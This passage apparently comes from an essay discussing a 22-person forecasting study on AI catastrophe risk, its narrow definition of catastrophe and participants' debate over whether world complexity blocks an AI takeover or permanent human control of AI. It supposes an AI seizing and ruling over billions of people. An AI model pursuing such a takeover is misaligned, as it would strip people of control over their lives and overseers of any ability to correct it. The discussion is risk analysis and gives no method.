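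The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these views are. It also counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as a catastrophe, so an AI that ruled billions of living people would not have qualified. This makes friction look more important than it would be for takeover. When the forecasts covered the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, the groups were much closer, with medians of 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried.

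Blake, a sceptical participant, thought the world so complicated that events would probably take a course nobody had predicted. Another participant, Wesley, asked, "Why does the complexity save you?", since most of the unpredicted courses might also be bad. (Both names are pseudonyms.) Complexity hurts any plan that needs one particular result, so it should make a deliberate takeover harder than Wesley's question suggests. But it should also make it harder to keep control of AI permanently, since that needs one particular result too.
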